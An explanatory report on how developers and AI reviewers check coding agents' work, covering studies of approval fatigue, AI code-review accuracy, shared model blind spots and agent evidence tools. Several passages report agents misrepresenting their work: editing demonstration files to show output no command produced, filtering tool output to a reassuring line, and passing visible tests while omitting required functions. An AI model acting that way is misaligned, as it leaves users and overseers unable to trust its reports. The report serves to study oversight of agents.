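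*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect of an AI label. In the study, 447 software engineers at Microsoft reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The description of each piece randomly presented its author as a junior or very senior engineer who had or had not used AI.

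Disclosing AI use had no clear effect on ratings of the author's competence (−0.034 on a standardized scale, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061). Labelling the author as senior clearly raised engineers' ratings, by 0.178 for the author's competence and 0.148 for the effectiveness of the identical code. Information on the screen, such as a job title, can therefore shift reviewers' judgements even when it is not evidence that the code works.

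Of these engineers, 97.8 per cent used AI to write code themselves, which may explain why they did not mark others down for it. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9 per cent less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the AI label, which was in the description of the change. They mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the label and in 7 of 236 on code without it.

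The experiments do not prove that reviewers fail to apply the standards they describe. Labelling a short piece of code isolates the effect of knowing its author, whereas Rahman and colleagues' respondents were thinking of whole pull requests. Their most common complaint was that the code might not fit the rest of the project, a problem that barely arises in a snippet. It appeared in 64 of the 158 answers that called AI work harder to approve. At Microsoft, a named human remained responsible for the code, so the worry about ownership did not arise either.

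The experiments give little reason to expect that an AI label alone will make people more careful. A reviewer may intend to reason through every critical case in AI-written code and still accept a wrong revision because the code is hard to follow.

### Reliance after hundreds of sessions

Developers' habits may also change as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving anything by hand in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.

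Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That fits Wu and colleagues' survey, in which 57 per cent said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

These figures may have more mundane explanations. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, so some people may just have learned where the setting was. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the product, and may have been more willing to trust it from the start. An interruption also does not always mean that the user has found a mistake. According to Anthropic's classification, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, because the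 agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent.

Like acceptance rates, the rates of interruption and automatic approval cannot show whether reliance is calibrated. Two users who interrupt equally often may differ in how many of their interruptions fall on turns that have gone wrong, and a user who switches on automatic approval may inspect the finished work thoroughly or not at all.

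The approval figure will probably become even harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated classifier rather than the user checks each action, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. From then on, a session without manual approval may mean only that the user kept the default.

### Ninety-seven per cent approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justified the new default by reporting that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't establish that. If only one command in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent, and a user who approved 97 per cent would be refusing too many.

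An experiment in the same article is more informative because the researchers knew the right answer. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on a coding task with permission prompts. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

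The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands. Ordinary users refuse about 3 per cent of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, then late in a session they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. This comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes two groups of people.

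The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People in the maze experiments relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake, so developers might do better with their own files. Anthropic was also presenting evidence for its own product decision. Still, the fall within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, since nothing suggests that the dangerous commands became safer.

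The 13.6 per cent figure is for permission prompts, which come before an action, so it does not estimate how many faulty changes developers catch when they read a completion report on finished work. In both cases, though, people see a long series of requests, most of them fine, and can continue with one click.

The same users are much less compliant when Claude Code shows them a plan, rejecting 39 per cent of them. They probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds or want to adjust a detail, not because the plan is bad. But a user can compare a plan with what she asked for, whereas judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and some idea of why the agent wants to run it. The developer at the shop would probably notice a plan to "include orders dated 31 March at midnight" sooner than the same mistake in the command that runs the tests.

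### Learning or habit

A user may check less because she has learned that her agent has become more reliable, or because approving has become a habit. The acceptance rate rises in both cases.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for this change in 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. It compared each person's reviews with their own earlier ones, so the result can't come from lenient reviewers replacing strict ones. Approval rose and scrutiny declined as reviewers gained experience with agents. But all four agents in the data received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have been responding sensibly to better code, a possibility noted in the paper.

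*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) follows 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same changes appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, which suggests that agents may not be the cause.

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. For example, if approvals had risen by ten percentage points among developers working with agents and by nine among the others, only one point would be attributed to the agents. Awan concludes that the decline in thoroughness reflects a wider trend in software development. Both studies use the same public dataset of agents' pull requests, so the rise in approval in *Habituation at the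 Gate* may be partly due to this trend.

That doesn't fully rule out an effect from the agents. Developers in the comparison repositories may have used AI without leaving a visible trace, or grown used to it elsewhere. In that case, the subtraction would remove part of the effect it should measure. Awan also found that developers working with agents wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8 per cent longer and did somewhat more testing. An agent can write both the descriptions and the tests, so these increases may have taken developers little extra effort and may not show greater care.

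Researchers would need to know which approved changes were faulty to tell learning from habit. Suppose a reviewer approves 70 of 100 changes at first and 90 of 100 a year later. If the share of the agent's changes that are correct has also risen from 70 to 90 per cent, her approval rate still matches it. If that share is still 70 per cent, at least 20 of the 90 changes she approves are faulty.

Users face the same difficulty when they learn from experience, because they count only the faults they notice. Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 pieces of work are faulty and the shop's developer finds ten of the faults, so the agent appears to her to be right 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, the comparison with the payment provider's list no longer seems worth 20 minutes, and she stops making it. She then notices even fewer faults, and the agent seems even more reliable. An occasional thorough check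 of work she was ready to accept would correct her estimate, even if the check was not worth the time for that task alone.

### Users who cannot read the code

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, reviewers' most common standard for AI work was to reason through the critical cases themselves. A growing number of people who use coding agents cannot do this by reading the code, and even those who can may lose track of what the agent has written.

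In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

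Students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time but did much worse on the questions, even though the agent showed its edits line by line for them to accept or reject and summarized what it had done. The study had no group that used the agent without these displays, so they may have helped a little, but they did not give students as much understanding as writing the code did.

Students who pasted the task description into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though weaker students may have been more likely to work that way. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming built games as accurate as those of students who knew more, but understood their own games less well. An observer could therefore infer little from a game's quality about whether the student who built it could explain or check it.

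The agent used GPT-4.1, which is old by late-2026 standards, and the students did not know they would be asked about their code. The study also measured how well the students understood their code rather than whether they could catch faults in it. A user might judge a working game by playing it, without knowing which functions it contains.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that many people without a programming background get results. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model inferred users' occupations and judged whether they had achieved what they wanted. In sessions that changed code, people in software-related occupations reached "verified success" 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

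Knowledge of the subject made more difference. In sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, users whom the model rated as novices at their task reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for those rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic's example of an expert is in almost the same position as the shop's bookkeeper: an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must follow and notices when it mishandles the end of the month.

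But the classifier identified "verified" success from signs such as passing tests, saved changes and the user's own confirmation, which don't establish that the code was correct. If the bookkeeper had thanked the agent for fixing the March report and the tests had passed, the session could have counted as a verified success with the midnight fault still in place. The figures therefore can't show whether people who don't read code accept more faulty work than programmers do. If they do, their confirmations would raise their measured success.

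Such users can judge whether the program does what they need in cases they know well. The bookkeeper can ask to see the order from 3 p.m. on 31 March in the report and compare the total with the payment provider's. The second check might catch a fault that nobody thought to test for.

Other faults don't show in the result. If the agent's fix had also let anyone on the internet open the sales report, the bookkeeper would still see the same orders and correct total.

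## What a second AI's review adds

Another AI can read the code that the bookkeeper can't, and many teams now have one review each change before merging it into the shared code. The last item in the shop agent's documented report was a review by a second AI that found no problem. How much this should reassure the developer depends on what the reviewer examined and how often it approves faulty work.

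### How an AI review is made

An AI reviewer is usually a language model with much the same tools as a coding agent. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave their reviewer the original bug report and a copy of the software with the change applied. The reviewer could read files, run commands and write its own tests, and it returned a pass or fail verdict with a list of findings. The reviewers that Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* also received the pull request's title and description. They listed problems from most to least serious but gave no verdict.

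Tools often show the review's result beside the code. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* used a display with the changed lines on the left, the AI's comments on the right, and a recommendation to accept or reject below. Hovering over highlighted code opened a longer explanation.

A verdict in such a display may be based on very little checking. In the *Lights-off* study, the best model ran code in 9.7 per cent of its turns and mostly read and searched files. Some reviewers also trusted misleading pull request descriptions. At the lowest of three effort settings in Shen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 ran no tests in 23 of 90 reviews. It approved 18 patches (proposed code changes) without any intermediate reasoning, and six of those were wrong.

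### What an approval is worth

Shen and colleagues tested how often AI reviewers approve patches that look right and pass a benchmark's ordinary tests but fail stricter ones. Three Claude models, each at low, medium and high effort, reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. Of these patches, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

At high effort, Opus caught 30 of the 55 wrong patches (55 per cent) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6 per cent). The smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, caught about half the wrong patches and rejected slightly more of the correct ones. An approval from Opus is therefore about twice as likely for correct work as for faulty work. Under the updating rule, it would raise the shop developer's confidence from 70 to 83 per cent, still short of the 89 per cent at which she could skip the comparison with the payment provider's list. A rejection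 is much stronger evidence and would lower her confidence to 20 per cent.

Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. A language model compared the failing tests with the bug reports for the 55 wrong patches. It classified the tested behaviour as not required by the report for 32 patches and as clearly required for only six. Opus at high effort approved one of those six. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but the true catch rate for faults that matter to users could be well above 55 per cent.

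The verdict also leaves out some of what the reviewer noticed. Across all models and settings, 290 reviews approved a wrong patch, and 111 of them described the defect that the stricter tests exposed. A user would need to read the comments as well as the "pass" verdict to learn of the defect and decide whether it mattered.

AI reviewers are improving quickly. The *Lights-off* study used 1,000 past pull requests from public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best model available in February 2026 mentioned the bug among its first five comments in 47.7 per cent of cases, and the best in July did so in 71.9 per cent. Models did much worse on company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Every pull request in the benchmark contained a known bug, so these figures don't measure how often AI reviewers wrongly reject good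 code.

### Shared blind spots

A second AI's review, like a second test, adds most when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the first AI. A reviewer built on the same model as the shop's agent may share the assumption about order dates that led to the faulty fix, and so approve it.

Shen and colleagues' results show that related models can miss many of the same wrong patches. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort approved 26 and Haiku at high effort approved 28. Both approved 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 expected if their misses had been unrelated. Haiku approved about four in five of the wrong patches that Opus had approved, so a second approval added little. Asking the same model again may add even less, since none of 20 repeated Opus reviews changed the verdict. Part of the overlap probably comes from patches that are hard for any reviewer to judge, or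 wrong only by a very strict standard.

Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review has a more basic problem than using the same model twice. Without a statement of what the software should do, a reviewer can compare the code only with itself and with what the model learned in training. Zietsman compared such reviews with executable specifications, written examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests. For the shop, one might read: "Given an order placed at 3 p.m. on 31 March, when I request the March report, then the order appears."

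Each of Zietsman's three experiments used five short functions, each with one planted bug. Each reviewer examined every function five times. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them every time.

The second used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. At first, comments in the code stated those conventions, so the reviewer had a specification after all. After Zietsman removed the comments, Claude still found three of the five bugs in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, a method of estimating interest rates that bond traders would not use. In all five runs it raised a different concern and declared the calculation correct.

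The third experiment added reviewers from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude asserted in every run that the swapped values were the official ones, while Google's Gemini found the error every time. But all four reviewers missed a medical coding rule in all 20 runs. A reviewer from another company can catch an error that the first one misses, unless both lack the relevant knowledge.

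The executable specifications were bound to catch every bug, because Zietsman wrote them to expose bugs whose location was already known. A real specification can omit the case that matters. The experiments are also very small, and the models are older than those in Shen and colleagues' study. Still, the experiments show a kind of fault that better models may not fix. A reviewer cannot know a rule that nobody has written down, such as the bookkeeper's practice of leaving refunded orders out of the sales report.

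### The same patches with different evidence

The evidence a reviewer receives can matter more than which model does the reviewing. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers varied the evidence given to weaker AI models that judged a stronger model's work. No people served as reviewers.

The main set was 154 attempts by an agent running GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in Python software. The projects' official tests, which the agent never saw, marked 101 as defective. In 76 of those, the agent had left out something the task required.

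One task concerned Django's "isnull" search option, which selects records by whether a field is empty and should accept only True or False. The agent added a test and a guard that rejected any value not in the list (True, False). Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the guard accepted 1 and the official test failed, even though the guard looks right.

A reviewer could learn about such a patch from three kinds of evidence:

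- The agent's own statements, including its summary and the test output in its work record.
- Organised but unchecked evidence. Software sorted the changed code, matched it to the requirements and added warnings about what might be missing, without testing whether the warnings were true.
- Evidence backed by execution, meaning the result of a check that the review system itself had run.

Each reviewer voted five times on every patch, and the majority decided whether to accept it, reject it or answer "uncertain". The researchers used 32 of the 154 attempts, all on Django, to design the experiment and kept the other 122 for the final comparison.

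When the reviewers saw only the code change, they approved nearly everything. The smallest, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, accepted all nine incomplete patches in the design set. GPT-4.1 caught 27 per cent. Providing the agent's full work record didn't solve the problem. With that record, the reviewer's majority vote on the isnull patch was "uncertain".

Organised evidence led the reviewers to reject more patches, both defective and acceptable. GPT-4.1 now rejected 91 per cent of the defective patches in the design set, but also 86 per cent of the acceptable ones. At those rates, a rejection is almost no evidence of a defect, and would lower the shop developer's confidence only from 70 to 69 per cent. The design set had just 11 defective and 21 acceptable patches, but the larger set showed a similar weakness.

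The warnings explain much of this. For one correct patch to a PHP tool, the software warned, accurately, that the change touched test files and might affect how other code behaved. Warnings can help when they identify a real fault. In 15 artificial cases, the researchers removed a piece of a correct patch and told the reviewer exactly what was missing, and GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 53 to 100 per cent. In real work, someone would have to find the fault before they could give that hint.

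Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers the official test results. For each reviewer, they used the design set to decide whether to keep the unchecked warnings alongside the results. They then ran the comparison on the remaining 122 patches, 90 of which were defective.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, organised evidence | Over-rejection, organised evidence | Catch rate, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
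|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Five of the six models improved on both measures, and the smallest model with official test results did far better than the largest ones without them. The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the same tests decided which patches counted as defective. A reviewer only had to repeat the result, though some still failed to do so. In another part of the study, Llama rejected a correct patch for failing the official tests, but cited the line reporting that they had passed. When a check is conclusive, software can apply the result directly, so the user doesn't have to rely on a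 model's reading of it.

### Checks without the official tests

A developer has no official tests for her agent's next task, so Guo and colleagues built a staged review system to see how much automatic checks could achieve in their place. The system first rejected submissions that changed nothing and patches that caused a clear programming error. A language model then wrote a test from the task and the patch, and the system used the test only if the original code failed it. It accepted patches that passed the test and rejected those that failed. Anything still undecided went to the small Llama reviewer.

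On 121 of the held-out patches, this system rejected 76 per cent of the defective ones but also 66 per cent of the acceptable ones. On 59 attempts by an agent running Gemini, it rejected 80 and 67 per cent respectively. The automatic stages decided only 36 of the 121 cases. The other 85 went to Llama, which made 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections.

The generated tests were weak evidence too. Only 30 per cent of the patches that the system accepted for passing one were correct, compared with about 26 per cent of all the patches in the set, though the patches that reached a usable test may have differed from the rest. A failure was more informative, since 82 per cent of the patches rejected at that stage were defective, compared with 74 per cent overall.

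Each of these tests had failed before the change, as test-driven development requires. One test covered only one part of its task, and the agent's patch got that part right but another part wrong. The shop agent's own test had the same gap.

### A verifier that starts from the specification

A reviewer can do better if it writes its tests from a full specification before it sees the code. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried this on three small services, such as one for booking rooms. Each service had ten written requirements. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Then a verifier, a second copy of the same model in a new conversation, wrote tests from the requirements alone, read the code, and added more tests.

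The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. On average, the builder's tests detected 85.1 per cent of the faults and the verifier's detected 95.4 per cent. The verifier's tests detected 11 of the faults more often than the builder's did, the builder's detected one more often, and the two sets did equally well on the other 34. Typically, the builder had implemented a subtle rule correctly but had not tested it, so its tests would not have failed if a later change broke the rule.

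A verifier running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 detected only 85.1 per cent, no more than the builder. In Zietsman's fuel-reserve case, a model from another company did find what Claude could not, but that reviewer needed a fact that was missing from the code, whereas Sion and April put the necessary facts in the specification. The benefit in their study probably came from a fresh look at the requirements. The comparison can't separate the effect of changing companies from a difference in the two models' ability.

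The study also shows that a tool can block correct programs if it uses a reviewer's tests to block programs automatically. All the finished programs were correct, but the same-model verifier blocked 14 of 15 when every test was used as written. Many of its tests needed input values that the researchers' software failed to supply, so those tests crashed on any program. The number of blocked programs fell to eight when the researchers ran those tests properly, and to two when they counted only tests that a known correct version passed.

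A user who saw only "blocked by independent verification" would have distrusted 14 good programs. The reasons for the blocks would have been more informative. In one run, the builder replied that the tests had been called without their arguments and correctly left its code alone. No faulty program reached verification, so the study doesn't show how many it would have blocked.

### Reviewing agents on a healthcare platform

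*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) follows someone in the bookkeeper's position for six months. She had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build a platform that handles notes, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. A separate agent reviewed each change in a new conversation. She then tried the change on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. She occasionally had new agents audit larger parts of the system.

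Confirmed problems became permanent checks. Ferris and Bonilla compared these checks with four outside lists of security concerns that nobody had consulted when building them. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items on the lists. That is a good result for someone who could not read the code, but it shows only that a check existed for each of those items, not that it worked. The case study does not report how many faults the reviewing agents found or missed.

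It does describe failures in the checks and reviews around the code. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that anyone could restore the data. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks did not affect it. The most damaging monitor wrongly classified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

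The operator could judge a page or a payroll screen by using it. She couldn't judge a backup that way, and the signals that reassured her about backups were misleading. She learned to recreate a failure deliberately and see whether the check detected it: "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The builder and the regular reviewers all used Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots, but the records aren't enough to tell whether that caused any of these failures.

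### What people do with an AI's review

In surveys, reviewers say they hold AI-written work to a higher standard, but a second AI's opinion may still influence them. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* showed 34 people nine small Python changes with reviews by GPT-4o, an older model. Each person saw three changes with each of three displays.

| What the display included | Stated trust (1–5) | Recommendation followed |
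|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and explanations attached to the code | 3.99 | 77% |

People trusted the fullest display significantly more than the bare recommendation, but they did not follow it significantly more often. Behaviour differed clearly only between the bare recommendation and the version with reasons. Only people using the fullest display questioned the AI's reasoning in their written comments, and one of them noticed that the argument seemed to contradict the recommendation. The extra detail may have given participants more to disagree with.

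This result can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's judgement, because every recommendation matched the project's decision. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 100 per cent. A programming error also paired certain changes with certain displays more often than others, which could explain part of the difference.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find more faults after seeing an AI's review. They had 29 experienced developers review small programs containing planted problems, from confusing documentation to logic errors. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. For a third group of reviews, the researchers gave them a list of every planted problem and presented it as an AI's work.

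Developers found a median of 50 per cent of the planted problems both on their own and with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 had already pointed out 42 per cent on average, so they added little to its list. They kept 89 per cent of its points and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. With GPT-4's help, they wrote longer reviews, but the additional points were mostly minor. They saved no time and were no more confident. When they were given a complete list of the problems, they usually reported everything on it, but still saved no time because they had to check each point.

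With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. GPT-4 is also far behind current AI reviewers, and a better initial list of issues should improve the developers' final list. Even with a better model, though, developers might still search only the code the model flags. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers write their own comments before reading the AI's, but they did not test that order.

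In everyday work, developers are choosier about what they act on. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that they adopted 16.6 per cent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5 per cent of those from human reviewers. Keeping an AI's comment in a review, as Tufano and colleagues' participants did, takes no effort, but changing the code takes work and can break something. The adoption rates don't show how many of the rejected suggestions were right.

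No known experiment has given people a current AI's reviews of an agent's finished work, included some wrong approvals, and counted how much faulty work people caught and how much correct work they rejected. Sion and April call for a study of whether evidence from an independent verifier improves people's decisions about release. The least studied case is the shop developer's, where the reviewer found nothing. If people mostly look where an AI's comments point, a review without comments may give her no reason to look at the line that handles midnight.

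## What agent tools show and what practitioners report

The shop agent's documented report is tidier than many real ones. What a user sees when a task ends depends on the product, its settings and often whether she asked for evidence. It also matters whether software captured each piece of evidence as the agent worked, or the agent wrote it or copied it into a message.

### Claude Code

Claude Code's documentation mostly advises users to ask the agent for evidence, which then arrives as part of the agent's own message. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends having the agent show the test output, the command it ran and the result, or a screenshot, instead of asserting success. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* suggests adding an instruction to the project's settings file to always run the tests and show the output before reporting that a task is complete.

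The desktop app does more by default. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code Desktop*, the agent checks its changes after every edit by opening the user's program in a built-in browser, clicking buttons, filling in forms and taking screenshots. The user can watch or try the program herself. The browser produces the screenshots, but the agent decides what to capture. At the shop, the agent could take a genuine screenshot of a March report that contains the agent's own untimed test order.

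Users can also set up a gate that keeps the agent working until a check passes. One kind is a "Stop hook", a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. But if the hook blocks the agent eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides it and ends the turn. Another kind is a goal that a separate evaluator checks after every turn. If the agent stalls, the run can end with the goal unmet. A user who comes back to a finished session therefore can't assume her check passed.

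### OpenAI Codex

OpenAI trained Codex to cite terminal logs and files so that users can check what it did. A picture on the launch page shows the summary and changed lines for a small fix to the handling of special characters in file names, beside a terminal window with one passing test. OpenAI also tells users on that page that they still need to review and validate the code themselves.

A citation connects a claim to the captured log, which makes misquotation easy to spot, but it can't restore what the agent left out. For the agent that filtered Biome's output down to a reassuring summary line, a citation would have led the user to the same line.

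These descriptions date from May 2025, and the product has changed since. An independent blog post, *Inside the Codex App Workspace* (2026), describes three additions to the Codex app in April 2026: a pane for GitHub review comments, a sidebar showing the agent's plan, sources and generated files, and a viewer for documents such as spreadsheets.

| What the user sees | Where it comes from | When it appears |
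|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: test output in the final message | The agent copies it | Anthropic advises users to ask for it |
| Claude Code desktop: browser checks and screenshots | The browser captures them, and the agent chooses what to try | By default, after every edit |
| Claude Code desktop: review comments beside the changes | A model writes them | When the user presses "Review code" |
| Claude Code desktop: continuous-integration results | The server that ran the checks | After a pull request opens |
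| Codex: cited terminal logs | Software stores the log, and the agent chooses what to cite | By default, through the model's training |
| Codex app: plan and sources | The agent supplies them | In the sidebar, while the agent works |

The third and fourth rows are based on Anthropic's *Preview review and merge with Claude Code*. Both companies' tools also show the changed lines, which software finds by comparing the files before and after.

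### GitHub, Cursor and Google Antigravity

Three other products combine captured and composed evidence in similar ways. GitHub's cloud agent delivers its work as a pull request with an agent-written description, and software keeps a session log that the user can open. Cursor announced in February 2026 that its cloud agents would attach screenshots, videos and logs to their work. Google launched Antigravity in November 2025 and presented "artifacts" as a standard part of the product. These include plans and walkthroughs written by the agent, as well as screenshots and browser recordings. These products change often, so current defaults may differ from those at launch.

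GitHub's research group is also testing a more demanding kind of evidence. In *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, a team first agrees on what the software should do. The agent then writes the code together with a mathematical proof, which a program called Verus checks. Tests cover what the team can't prove. The reviewer then reads a "receipt" instead of every line of code.

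The checker's verdict doesn't depend on what the agent claims, but a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. If the shop's rule said "on or before 31 March" and the software treated that as midnight at the start of the day, the proof would succeed even though that afternoon's orders were missing. A diagram on the project's page shows reviewers spending less time at the end and more on the plan, but its proportions are illustrative, not measured.

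### Building a demonstration from executed commands

The programmer Simon Willison built Showboat and Rodney to see what his agents had made without testing everything by hand. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built*, says that passing tests don't mean the software works, and that he never trusts a feature until he has seen it running. Before he had the tools, he often told agents to start the program and try the new feature once the tests had passed. He designed both tools with cloud agents in mind, and he often directs those agents from his phone.

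Showboat is a small command-line program that an agent uses to build a demonstration document. It has commands to start the document, add a written note and add an image. Another command, "exec", runs a command the agent supplies and adds both that command and its output to the document. At the shop, the agent could use "exec" to create an order and request the March report. The agent would write the notes, but Showboat would capture the output.

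If a step goes wrong, the agent can remove the latest section with "pop". This keeps the document readable, but it also means a clean demonstration doesn't prove that everything worked the first time.

Another command, "verify", reruns the document and checks whether anything has changed. Willison isn't entirely convinced by its design. Harmless changes in output are a likely difficulty, for instance when the output contains the time or the first run already added a record to the database. A match is also weak evidence if the demonstration used the wrong example, since the shop agent's untimed order would appear in the report on every rerun.

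Willison has also seen agents bypass Showboat. The demonstration is an ordinary text file, so agents sometimes edit it directly, and it can then contain output that no command produced. He doesn't report how often this happens. Someone who reran the commands would catch invented output if it differed from the real output.

Willison (2026) gave a later version of Showboat the ability to send each section to another computer as the agent adds it, so that people could follow a document as it grows. This might also make tampering harder, because editing the local file afterwards would not by itself change the copy already sent.

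### Showing the browser

Rodney, the companion tool for web pages, lets an agent start a browser, open a page, click on something, read the page's title and take a screenshot, each with a separate command. In Willison's example, the commands open a website, follow a link and read the title of the new page. The agent can put these commands into a Showboat document, so a reader can see which click led to which screenshot.

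Willison's next tool, a command described in *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (2026), records the browser as it follows a "storyboard", a file listing the pages to open, the buttons to click and the text to type. He asked an agent running GPT-5.5 to review its project's latest changes, create a demonstration database and record the new features, and the agent wrote the entire storyboard.

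In the example, the routine enters three rows of data into a table and waits for the message "3 rows inserted." It then creates a new table from pasted data. The waiting steps make the video slightly more informative than a plain recording, since the routine presumably stalls if an expected message never appears.

The storyboard also replaces the browser's clipboard with a stand-in that only stores the text it receives. When the video shows the user pressing a button and the page displaying "Copied", it shows that the button works with the stand-in, but not whether it works with a real clipboard. There may be a good reason for the substitution, since automated browsers often restrict clipboard access, but viewers can't see it in the video and have to read the storyboard to find out what was real. A test with a mock has the same problem, but the video looks more convincing.

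### The Claude Code team's preferred tests

Willison's tools produce evidence for a person to look at, whereas the Claude Code team puts more weight on checks that agents run themselves. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that Claude writes about 90 per cent of the team's code and also reviews it. He says a developer can supervise only one or two agents at a time without agent-run checks, but dozens or hundreds with them. This is the maker's account of its own product, and it gives few measurements. In the main one, from internal tests, a separate grader improved success at generating structured files by up to 10 points. That figure is a best case and measures the quality of the work, not how well users judge it.

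Osmani recommends three kinds of test. One is the end-to-end test, which follows a user's whole path through the running program, such as putting an item in a basket, paying and reaching the confirmation page. He considers these tests hard to cheat because they pass only if the whole feature works. At the shop, a test that placed an order through the website on the afternoon of 31 March would have given the order a realistic time and exposed the fault. But Ma and colleagues' agents passed every test of a table's visible behaviour while leaving main functions out of the library they were supposed to deliver. In an earlier article, *Agentic Verification* (2026), Osmani also warns that end-to-end tests are slower and less reliable than tests of small pieces of code, and prefers a few valuable ones.

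A property test starts from a rule that should always hold, for example that every order paid in March appears in the March report. A library then generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break the rule, and reduces any failure to the smallest example that still shows it. Osmani values this because the inputs don't come from the agent's idea of what might go wrong. They still partly depend on whoever writes the test, though, because somebody has to specify what kind of input to generate. If the shop's agent asked for random dates without times, even a thousand orders would miss the midnight fault.

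A differential test gives the old and new versions of a program the same inputs and compares the results. Osmani recommends it for migrations, where the results should match except for a list of approved changes. It could also have helped the shop. If the developer had run both versions on the real orders from March, she would have expected a day's worth of new orders to appear but seen almost none.

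The tests also need protection. Osmani warns that if a test fails at random, the agent learns to run it again instead of fixing the code. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends saving a test before the fix begins and installing a hook that stops the agent from editing test files. It calls such a test "proof the bug is gone", which is too strong because the test covers only the examples in it.

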